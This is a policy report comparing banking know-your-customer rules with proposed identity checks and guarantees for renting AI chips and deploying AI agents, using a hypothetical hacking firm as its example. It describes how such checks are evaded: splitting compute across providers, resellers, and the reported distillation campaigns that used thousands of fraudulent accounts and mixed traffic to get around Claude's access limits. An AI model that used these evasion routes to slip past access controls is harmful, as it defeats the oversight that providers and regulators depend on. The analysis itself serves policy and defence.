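# Identity checks and guarantors as conditions for access to AI computing power and for deploying AI agents

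## What an identity check and a guarantee are, and what they would govern

An identity check requires applicants to show who they are before they can, for example, open a bank account or rent a machine. A guarantee is another party's agreement to bear the loss if the applicant defaults or does harm. Banks, courts and lenders have long used both. Since about 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out whether anyone who wants to rent thousands of AI chips, use a restricted model or release an autonomous agent should first have to prove their identity and find a guarantor.

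Compute is the processing capacity, supplied by chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A compute provider is a company that rents out access to chips in its data centres. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as browsers, accounts and payment cards. Its deployer is the person or organisation that starts it and grants its permissions. In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

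### Claiming, verifying, judging purpose, monitoring

"Know your customer", or KYC, is a provider's duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, what the customer wants the service for, and whether to serve them. Identity verification is the part of KYC that tests a claimed identity against evidence such as a passport, a live selfie or a company register. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two terms. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses them as synonyms, whereas *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists possible requirements ranging from a company's tax number to ongoing monitoring of how much computing power it buys. The distinction is useful because a provider can do one of these things well and another hardly at all.

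An applicant can claim an identity just by filling in a form. Estonia's government has drafted a bill that would let people register a code for an agent that acts for them. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* quotes a manager at the technology company Cybernetica who objects that registration achieves nothing unless the agent also gets a strong means of authentication.

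*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out three steps for verifying the claim. The checker collects enough evidence to single out one person in the population it serves, confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and then confirms that the applicant is the person to whom the evidence was issued. A thief with a genuine stolen passport would fail only the last step. The guidelines cover only natural persons. A company can't be compared with a photograph, so the checker has to ask for proof of incorporation and a list of directors, and then identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Egan and Heim use a US Treasury definition of beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls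 at least 25 per cent of it. Five partners who each own a fifth would all fall below the ownership threshold, though some might still qualify through substantial control.

None of this settles whether the applicant is fit to have what they ask for, a much harder judgement that Temoshok and colleagues expressly leave outside their guidelines. Egan and Heim would have providers ask for a general account of what the compute is for, but they concede that such statements are difficult to verify, since some providers design their services so that they cannot look at a customer's data. The libertarian Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* raises the same problem for AI companies. A security tester working for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware crew may type an identical request to map a network's exposed services, and both will say they are testing security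 if the company asks why.

Monitoring begins after a provider admits a customer. It can catch a customer whose use departs from the stated purpose, such as one who claimed to be running a finished model but whose chips show the pattern of training a new one. It can also catch problems that verification cannot, such as a genuine customer who has sold the account. Monitoring works to some extent even when the provider doesn't know who the customer is, because the provider can still notice suspicious conduct and stop it.

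### Vouchers and guarantors

Vouching is a third party's statement that an applicant is genuine or trustworthy, whether or not the third party loses anything if the statement is wrong. Temoshok and colleagues formally define the role of an "applicant reference", who can vouch for someone's identity or for circumstances such as homelessness. This helps people who lack the usual documents. Under their definition, the reference does not stand to lose anything for being mistaken.

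A guarantor vouches for an applicant and agrees to bear a stated loss if the applicant defaults or does harm. A party's stake is what it loses if misconduct is proved, which may be money, a licence, access or reputation. Under joint liability, every member of a group answers for any member's default. Someone who risks nothing has little reason to refuse a friend or a paying client, while the prospect of loss should give a guarantor a motive to investigate the applicant beforehand and monitor it afterwards. This motive is limited by the size of the stake, and a guarantor may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for the harm and so is only partly deterred by liability. Verification is still necessary, because a guarantee adds nothing when one shell company guarantees another with the same hidden owner.

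Proposals for AI contain few guarantors in this sense. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that each agent in a company should have at least one human who can "answer for" its actions. That person will often be the deployer or one of its employees, and a deployer who pays for damage done by its own agent is a liable party rather than a guarantor. The closest equivalent to a guarantor in the paper is an insurance company that assumes responsibility for some of an agent's actions.

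### Where a check can sit

Introductions to the subject, such as the one by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, usually say that cloud companies could check AI developers and that AI developers could check their users, but the full chain is longer. A hypothetical firm called Northmoor is two months old, with one director on the public register and an owner abroad whom no supplier has heard of. It says it tests hospital networks for weaknesses, but it intends to break into them.

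Suppose that Northmoor buys chips outright. The seller sees an order, a payment and a delivery address, but not how the chips are later used. It also loses control of the chips once they are delivered. Egan and Heim emphasize that nobody can recall an exported chip or control its use, whereas a provider can shut off rented access at any time.

A data-centre operator that only houses the chips sees racks, network traffic and power consumption. These can still reveal something about how the chips are being used, since Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers told kinds of computing job apart from power draw alone. But the operator's contract may be with an intermediary, in which case the operator has never dealt with Northmoor.

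A firm of this size would more probably rent computing power. The compute provider then holds a name, a billing address, card details and internet addresses, along with records of the hardware ordered, the hours used and the traffic between machines. It does not ordinarily see code or data. Heim and colleagues also record how easily a customer could falsify each kind of information. Customers can fake much of the information that identifies them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on identity. The billing record of chips and hours is hard to alter but does not show who the customer is.

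That record is still worth having, because it puts a ceiling on what the customer can have done. If Northmoor rents 2,000 chips for 500 hours, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the most it can have spent on any model is

2,000 × 500 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

A provider can only infer whether Northmoor trained a model at all. Classifiers have told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy, on a research dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubt that this figure would hold in commercial conditions, and think even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Northmoor could also divide the work among several providers, so that each would see only a small job.

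Northmoor may not need to train anything. If it uses an existing model, the model's developer can examine the requests and answers, but the compute provider cannot. The developer may also run a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts, and Northmoor could apply with a plausible letter about hospitals. The developer cannot see whether any hospital has hired the firm, or what happens to the answers once they leave its servers.

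Northmoor can avoid the developer's questions by going through a reseller, which buys access to compute or a model and sells it on. The developer then knows only the reseller, while the reseller knows Northmoor at least as a paying account. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one such service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed different customers' traffic to make detection harder.

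At the end of the chain, Northmoor is a deployer. It sets an agent to work on a hospital's network, and only Northmoor knows the agent's purpose, permissions and target. The hospital sees only incoming traffic. To close this gap, Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a number plate and the register behind it, and they stress that the identity need not be public. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that existing schemes of this sort make an agent locatable without tying a human to liability for it. Agents are also easy to create, so a scheme has to specify what to verify for each new one. In the scheme that *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes for China, a person passes identity verification once and then links each agent separately.

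### Exclusion, tracing and deterrence

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes leaving a meeting of internet standards engineers wondering why anyone wants to identify agents. Identity checks can serve three purposes, for customers as well as agents. A check may exclude some applicants, help investigators trace harm to whoever caused it, or deter harm by making punishment possible and letting applicants know this.

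A check that does one of these jobs may not do the others. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but in early 2026 it reported that three Chinese laboratories had drawn over 16 million exchanges from Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so exclusion failed. Tracing succeeded, if Anthropic is right, because it attributed each campaign to a named laboratory "with high confidence", and in one case to particular researchers. The attribution is the company's own, however, and concerns its competitors. As for deterrence, Anthropic describes the campaigns as growing, and the responses it lists are better detection, shared intelligence, stricter verification for some accounts and technical countermeasures, with no penalties among them.

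The gap between tracing and deterrence is easy to put in numbers. Let *g* be what a wrongdoer gains, *t* the chance that investigators trace the act, *p* the chance that a traced act leads to a penalty, and *L* the size of that penalty. Someone who calculates coolly will hold back only if

*t* × *p* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose an act brings a gain of $1 million and carries a penalty of $10 million, and tracing is near-perfect, with *t* at 0.9. If the culprit lives where domestic courts have little reach, *p* may be 0.05, and the expected loss is then $450,000, less than half the gain. The Cato Institute raises this problem when it objects that detection need not lead to enforcement, since a US subpoena has little force abroad. One possible remedy is a guarantor within reach of the courts, who would pay even if the culprit never did. But this deters the culprit only if the guarantor can recover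 the money from the culprit or refuses to sign in the first place.

Even when the culprit can be identified, there may be no law that assigns liability. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. *Binding Agent ID* treats the law as more settled, holding that the ordinary law of agency attributes an agent's acts to its principal. The two views are partly compatible, because a deployer who orders a break-in can be held responsible under either. Responsibility is in doubt when the agent does something that nobody asked for.

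An identity check can also exclude users without helping to trace anyone, and exclusion can even make tracing harder. Chan and colleagues mention credentials that would reveal only that some real person is responsible for an agent. A website could use these to turn away swarms of agents with nobody behind them, but it would have no name to give the police unless someone else kept a record linking the credential to a person. Some applicants who fail or decline a check will go to foreign services or run models on their own hardware, where, as the Cato Institute points out, no US laboratory can see them.

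### Tests for comparing cases

Banks, cloud companies, bail courts and village lending groups have little in common on the surface. Four questions make them comparable.

A provider that earns money from every customer it admits has a reason to be lenient when checking their identities, and a company that trains models in its own data centres would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues insist that such a company should not escape the rules by labelling its use as internal.

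Identity checks also differ in how much a false identity costs. Temoshok and colleagues grade verification by the attacks it is meant to resist. The lowest level targets automated mass enrolment, the middle one adds protection against basic forgery and stolen evidence, and the highest requires a trained agent to meet the applicant on site and collect a biometric such as a fingerprint. Stolen documents make false identities cheaper. In *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, Arlazarov, who runs a vendor in this market, reports that a crime forum advertised what it claimed were more than 170 million identity documents in September 2026, and argues from this case that checkers should store less data. The cost matters most to anyone who needs many identities, as in a Sybil attack, where one actor uses many false identities to gain influence or access meant for many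 separate people. A check that costs $50 to defeat adds little expense for one account but $1 million for 20,000, so its effect on a Sybil attack may differ greatly from its effect on a lone criminal.

It also matters who bears the loss if the check fails, and for agents this is disputed. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) compares a Senate bill of October 2026 with the commercial terms of one large provider. The bill would expose both the builders and the deployers of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking, while the provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If those terms hold, the provider, which is best placed to examine customers, has the least to lose from accepting a bad one. Honest applicants can also lose if thieves copy the documents they submitted.

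Finally, an identity check can wrongly exclude some users, most obviously people without standard documents. The Cato Institute adds start-ups, for which compliance is disproportionately expensive, and security researchers and journalists who will stop asking a model how attacks work if they believe someone is keeping a list. It still accepts a check where a developer gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. With so few applicants, the developer can examine each one properly.

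## Customer checks in banking

For decades, governments have required banks to check their customers, so there is a long record of what such a duty achieves. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, sets the international standard. FATF (2012) adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026. Each country implements them through its own laws.

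Recommendation 10 bans anonymous accounts and gives banks four duties. They must identify the customer and verify the identity against reliable, independent sources; identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify that identity too; understand what the customer wants the account for; and monitor the account once it is open. A bank that cannot complete the checks should turn the customer away and consider reporting the attempt. The US version, set out in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), has almost the same four duties.

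### A small company opens an account

Suppose that Northmoor, the two-month-old firm that claims to test hospital networks, has incorporated in Delaware and applies for an account at a US bank. The federal rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks* (eCFR) requires the bank to obtain the company's name, a physical location and a taxpayer number before opening the account. An individual would also have to give a date of birth. The bank may verify the customer's identity within a "reasonable time" after the account opens, so it has to decide in advance what an unverified customer may do with the account.

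To verify the company, the bank can look at certified articles of incorporation or a business licence, compare Northmoor's answers with a public database, or ask another bank for a reference. The bank must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Northmoor passes easily without forged papers or invented people, because the company exists and its documents are genuine.

The bank may rely on another financial institution that already knows Northmoor to do some of this work. That institution must be under federal supervision and must agree by contract to certify every year that it runs an anti-money-laundering programme and will perform the checks. It is in effect vouching for Northmoor, and a regulator can punish it for careless work. Under FATF's Recommendation 17, a bank that relies on someone else's check is still ultimately responsible for it.

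The bank then turns to the people behind the company. Under the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, it must identify everyone who reaches the 25 per cent threshold, counting indirect holdings, and one individual who runs the company. Suppose Northmoor's owner abroad holds 60 per cent of a holding company, which holds 40 per cent of Northmoor. His indirect share is

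0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24,

or 24 per cent, just under the threshold. If nobody else reaches 25 per cent, the bank needs only one name, and the director on the public register will do.

The remaining shareholders may be friends holding shares on the owner's behalf. The rule counts those shares as his, because it covers ownership through any "contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise". But the person who opens the account supplies the list of owners and certifies it, and the bank may rely on that list unless it knows of facts that reasonably call it into question. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* reports FinCEN's explanation that verifying a person's identity is different from establishing that the person owns the company. A bank could therefore check the director's passport carefully and still have the wrong owner on file.

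The bank then rates the customer's risk. US rules require it to understand the purpose of the relationship and build a risk profile from that, but largely leave the method to the bank. A typical form asks what the firm sells, where its clients are and how much money it expects to receive. Northmoor's director might answer that three hospitals will pay a total of about $40,000 a month. FATF's notes to Recommendation 10 list signs of higher risk, including nominee shareholders and an ownership structure more complex than the business seems to need. Northmoor has both, though the bank may not notice. The enhanced checks that FATF suggests include asking where the money comes from, getting a senior manager's approval and reviewing the account more often. The bank might ask for the hospital contracts, which would be a problem for Northmoor. Otherwise the checks would probably miss the firm's real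 plan, because the bank is looking for illicit funds and Northmoor's money may be legitimate at first.

Once the account is running, the bank can compare its payments with the $40,000 estimate. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer. Suppose that in its fourth month Northmoor receives $300,000 from a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it abroad the next day. The bank asks why and gets no convincing answer. It then has 30 days from when it first detected the facts to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, or up to 60 if it has no suspect. If a laundering scheme is still in progress,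 it must also telephone the authorities immediately.

The bank may not tell Northmoor about the report, and the law protects the bank from liability for making it. The reporting rule does not require the bank to stop the payment or close the account. A report mainly helps investigators trace money, and a customer can keep banking for months after the bank files one.

The bank must keep Northmoor's identifying information for five years after the account closes, but the five years for its description of the documents it checked start when it makes the record. If Northmoor stays for ten years, the bank could lawfully discard its description of the articles of incorporation after the first five.

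### The ownership rules in 2026

FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) introduced the ownership check because US banks previously did not have to know who owned or controlled their company customers, which let criminals use companies to bank anonymously. The requirement began to apply in 2018.

On 13 February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to repeat the beneficial ownership check whenever an existing company customer opens another account. Banks must still do the check at the first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the information they hold, and when their own risk procedures call for it. The American Bankers Association had lobbied for the change. Its president says in ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN eases beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2026) that US banks open between 140 and 160 million new accounts a year, though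 that total includes far more than company accounts. The change seems fairly harmless because a second copy of the same form adds little, but a bank that doesn't ask again may be late to learn that a company has changed hands.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, which would have created a government record separate from what customers tell their banks. FinCEN exempted US companies and US persons in March 2025. On 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete what US persons had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the requirement burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that ending it would not compromise national security.

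Foreign companies that register to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026), a note by the law firm Foley Hoag, identifies a possible gap, because foreigners could avoid reporting by forming a company inside the United States. Northmoor's owner did this when he chose Delaware. If he had registered a foreign company instead, it would have had 30 days to name him, assuming he met the register's own definition of an owner.

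National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) emphasizes that the rollback leaves banks' own duties in place, and it predicts further lawsuits over the August rule. But a bank may rely on what its customer says unless it knows of information that contradicts it, and a full register would have been an obvious place to find such information.

In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write the February relief into the regulation. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Under the proposal, a bank could take ownership data from a third party but would still need the customer's certification. For now, the 2016 rule applies, as relaxed in February.

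### Asking for a company that nobody can trace

A bank checking a company also depends on the firm that set the company up. If that firm never asked who its client was, the bank receives genuine papers that don't identify the person behind the company. To test how often this happens, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients who wanted an untraceable shell company, meaning one with no business of its own. Their study, *Global Shell Games* (2012), draws on more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 corporate service providers, the firms that make and sell companies, in 182 countries. One of the three mentions 21 invented would-be criminals in *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, an account published by Good Authority.

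The emails made the same basic request, and the researchers varied the details at random. In the baseline version, the client came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In one variant, he was a consultant on government procurement from a country with a reputation for corruption. In another, he had a nationality that providers might associate with terrorism and worked with Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. In further variants, the client was harmless but mentioned FATF's rules, mentioned the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

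Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent did not ask for any identity document. Many firms did not reply, which may mean that they refused or that they did not read the email. The share of all approaches that led to an offer without proper identification checks was therefore well below 48 per cent. The researchers also did not buy the companies, and some firms might have asked for a passport later.

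Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering more money sharply reduced requests for certified documents. Many firms also seemed indifferent to fairly obvious signs of crime, although FATF expects them to check riskier clients more closely.

Providers in tax havens complied more often than providers in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Good Authority describes a journalist at the US broadcaster NPR who set up one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. The provider in Belize followed the know-your-customer rule, while the one in Delaware asked no questions. US law did not generally require such providers to verify their clients, so the Delaware provider may not have broken any law.

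Anonymous companies matter because they recur in large corruption cases. *Global Shell Games*, a blog post by Sharman on the same project, cites a 2011 report in which 150 of 213 such cases involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts, which laundered $56.4 billion. Stricter law may not be enough, since firms can carry on as before after a government rewrites its rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) studies this gap between law and practice by combining a repeated version of the experiment with a record of regulatory changes between 1990 and 2015.

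### TD Bank

TD Bank failed to stop money laundering even though it had plenty of customers' names and its staff could see what was going on. In October 2024 the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. It agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to the Justice Department, FinCEN and two banking regulators. The Justice Department's announcement describes three laundering networks that moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023.

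The largest network moved over $470 million, much of it in cash over the counter. Its organiser, Da Ying Sze, put the money into accounts in other people's names and gave TD employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. When the network bought more than $1 million of bank cheques with cash in one day, one employee asked how that was not money laundering, and a back-office colleague answered, "oh it 100% is". US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and name the person who carries them out. TD left Sze's name off more than 500 of these reports, which covered over $400 million.

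Another network withdrew about $39 million from cash machines in Colombia, using dozens of cards that five TD employees had issued to it. A jewellery business ran nearly $120 million through shell-company accounts before the bank reported it.

Collecting more identity documents would have done little to prevent this. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's automated monitoring left out all domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and several other kinds of payment. The excluded payments made up 92 per cent of transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Senior managers expected the compliance budget to stay level from year to year, a policy known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm".

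The penalty was more than four times what the three networks moved, and the bank's gain from them, in fees and savings on compliance, must have been a small fraction of the penalty. A banking regulator separately capped the size of TD's US banks, which may hurt TD more than the fine. Managers would have paid for better monitoring if they had expected these penalties. Presumably they thought the penalties were unlikely or a long way off, and none came for most of a decade.

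### What the checks stop, and what they cost

TD is only one bank, and it is harder to tell whether the whole system reduces crime. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in the journal *Policy Design and Practice* in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy might be the least effective policy experiment in the world. He estimated that authorities recover roughly $3 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of about $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

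Other estimates of seizure rates are also low. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1 per cent of laundered money, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol reported in 2016 that EU states froze about 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds and ultimately confiscated about 1.1 per cent. The estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because nobody can count criminal income directly, but they all suggest that seizure is not a serious threat to organised crime.

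The evidence on costs is less reliable. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools, put worldwide spending on financial-crime compliance at $206 billion in 2023. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, reported much more modest figures for 11 American banks in 2020. Direct compliance costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. The sample was not representative, and the GAO left out indirect costs such as lost customers. Still, its figures are based on the banks' actual work and suggest that the burden falls hardest on small institutions.

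A more basic objection to Pol's calculation is that it measures seizure, while the main purpose of the checks may be deterrence. Pol's success rate is the money that authorities seize ($3 billion) divided by the criminal proceeds that exist with the checks in place ($3 trillion), or 0.1 per cent. If proceeds would have been $4 trillion without the checks, then the checks prevent $1 trillion of crime every year, a quarter of the total, but the success rate is the same as it would be if they prevented none.

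This defends the checks against Pol's conclusion but supplies no evidence that they work. In 2018, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday complained that governments had made minimal effort to evaluate the system and had not settled which of its goals mattered most. Colombia offers one of the few natural tests. It tightened its bank checks in 2008, and the economists Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that deposits then fell in municipalities with heavy drug trafficking, so launderers evidently reacted. But traffickers who move their money from a bank into cash or cattle are still trafficking, so the fall in deposits is evidence of exclusion from banking and only weak evidence about the amount of crime. Banks that had depended on those deposits also cut their lending in towns with little or no drug trade, a loss that compliance budgets do not include.

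The evidence on tracing is somewhat better. The US tax authority's criminal investigators reported that in about 87 per cent of the cases they recommended for prosecution in the fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the main suspect already appeared in a bank's filings. These filings include routine reports of large cash payments, which many honest shops generate, and investigators may have looked them up only after suspecting someone. The figure makes it plausible that bank records help to build cases, but it doesn't show how many cases would have failed without them.

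### Customers that banks would rather not have

Customer checks also lead banks to turn away people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a small money-transfer business earns its bank $500 a year, and a proper review of its transactions costs $2,000. The bank loses money on the customer even if the review finds nothing, and a mistake could bring a fine. Closing the account is cheaper, and refusing all such businesses is cheaper still. Bankers and regulators call this "de-risking".

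In a survey published in 2018, the GAO estimated that 80 per cent of banks along the US border with Mexico limited or did not offer accounts for customers in categories with a high risk of money laundering, because those customers attracted closer regulatory oversight. In a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US non-profits that worked abroad also reported difficulties with banks, mostly delays, extra fees and demands for more paperwork. Only about 6 per cent had lost an account. But for a charity paying for food or medicine in a war zone, a transfer that arrives a month late can cause much of the same harm as a closed account.

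The US Treasury concluded in 2023 that profitability was the main factor in these decisions, and that the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules is one of the things that make a customer unprofitable. That seems right, and it explains why instructions to banks to judge each customer individually have had limited effect. FATF (2025) changed its standards to promote financial inclusion, asking for measures "proportionate" to the risk and encouraging simpler checks where the risk is low. This saves banks some paperwork on their safest customers, but they still have little reason to keep an unprofitable customer that might attract an examiner's attention.

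The November 2026 proposal could instead make it harder for some immigrants to open business accounts. A beneficial owner could no longer use an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number, which the tax authority issues to people who are not eligible for a Social Security number. Crowell & Moring add that the proposal would expressly allow banks to ask about immigration status where they see signs of risk, which it does not define further, and that banks that ask could face discrimination claims. Immigrants with a foreign passport could still give its number, but those without one might be unable to open an account for their business at a new bank.

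### What banks have to work with

Banks check customers under supervision that companies selling access to chips or models may not face. A bank needs a licence to operate, and examiners visit it and can demand its files. When TD failed to do these checks properly, regulators could fine it, send in an outside monitor and limit its growth, and TD could not escape their authority without giving up its US business. US AI developers and compute providers need no comparable licence. A government that wanted them to check customers as banks do would first have to create much of that supervision.

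Banks also use information that others collect. The US Treasury publishes lists of sanctioned people and companies, and every bank in the country screens customers against them. AI companies in the United States must comply with the same sanctions, but the lists cover terrorists, arms dealers and associates of hostile governments, and most people who might misuse a model have never appeared on one. US law also lets banks share suspicions of money laundering with each other and protects them from liability when they do. If one bank expels a customer, the next bank the customer approaches may therefore already know about the suspicions.

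Payments are also easier to interpret than requests to an AI system. A payment has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, and a bank can compare it with what the customer said to expect. Northmoor's $300,000 stood out against a forecast of $40,000 a month, and noticing this took no knowledge of network security. A request to map a hospital's exposed services has no such baseline. Even with this advantage, TD accepted millions of dollars in cash over the counter while its own staff called it laundering.

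## Customer checks for rented AI chips in the United States

In 2023, no US law required a cloud company to verify who was renting its AI chips. Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but not from using them over the internet. Egan and Heim proposed to close this gap by giving compute providers duties modelled on those of banks. The United States has since used export law to introduce checks on rented chips, but these target companies from restricted countries rather than everyone who trains a powerful model.

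### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim chose compute as the point of control because the largest models need a lot of it and few companies supply it. By their figures, the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and most developers could not afford to build their own data centres. The main providers, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, are American, so the US government can regulate them. Providers can also use their billing records to work out how many operations a customer has bought.

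The checks would apply only above a threshold, initially set near the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the strongest models. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the scheme would have affected only a handful of developers, all of whom could afford to comply. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. They expected the compute used in training to double every six to twelve months, so after three years the largest training runs would use 8 to 64 times as much compute as the original threshold. If the threshold were not updated, it would soon cover many developers far from the frontier.

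A provider may not know at first how much compute a customer will buy. Egan and Heim suggest alerts at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, so that the provider can finish its checks before the customer reaches it. They would cut off a customer who reached the threshold unchecked. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more, and anyone who needs thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team.

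The provider would collect proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of directors and board members. It would also collect the date and place of birth, nationality, home address, official identity number and any aliases of key staff and every beneficial owner. It would check the answers against domestic and foreign government registers and, where relevant, ask who was subletting the compute. Most companies have already given their bank much of this information.

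The provider would report a customer to the government if it saw certain warning signs. Some are matches against sanctions lists or the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that face special export restrictions. Others require judgement: unclear funding, large data flows to or from a country of concern, or a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. A director's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern would also be a warning sign, so the reports could bring many harmless academics to the government's attention.

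Providers would keep records of the large requests they granted and refused. They would also share information, because a customer can split its purchases between them. A customer that bought 45 per cent of the threshold from each of three providers would reach 135 per cent in total without setting off any provider's 50 per cent alert. US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other about customers, so Egan and Heim ask for official guidance. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

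Egan and Heim doubt that providers would comply without penalties. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Their proposal therefore includes fines, possible rewards for whistleblowers, and a new unit in the Commerce Department. They also suggest that officials could themselves investigate some customers, since there would be so few.

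Egan and Heim hoped that the federal register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind shell companies, but the Treasury has since exempted US companies from it, which weakens this part of the plan. They also concede that the scheme would miss dangerous models that need little compute, including some that could help design biochemical weapons. It would also miss Northmoor, whose 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example are less than a fifth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ that outsiders estimate for GPT-4.

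### From foreign hackers to Chinese AI companies

In January 2021, before the proposal, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify and record the identity of people who applied for accounts. The order was meant to combat malicious hacking and covered cloud infrastructure in general, not just AI chips. President Biden promised to carry it out in his 2023 cybersecurity strategy. Egan and Heim suggested building on it, with a light check for every account and a full investigation above the AI threshold.

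In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs by foreigners. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described it as a proposal that December and said the department might revise it before the end of the year. The department appears never to have finalized the rule.

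The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, took a different approach in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). This "AI Diffusion Rule", published five days before Biden left office, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Certain buyers in 18 favoured countries and territories, including the United States, would have had to certify that they would not transfer chips elsewhere. According to a note on JD Supra, this commitment would also have covered renting out access to them. The rule had never been enforced when the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

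BIS next used customer checks as a condition for selling chips to China. Until January 2026 it presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to at most half of those to US customers, and require the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use.

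This gives a Chinese buyer the job of checking customers on behalf of the US government. BIS can penalise the buyer by refusing its next licence, but it has much less power to inspect a data centre in China than US bank examiners have to inspect TD, and it cannot recall the chips once they are there. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China creates enforcement problems and gives Chinese developers more computing power than they would otherwise have.

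### Whom the November 2026 rule covers

Chinese companies were meanwhile renting computing time on chips they could not buy, from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This was apparently within the law as BIS then enforced it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how these four countries became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on China.

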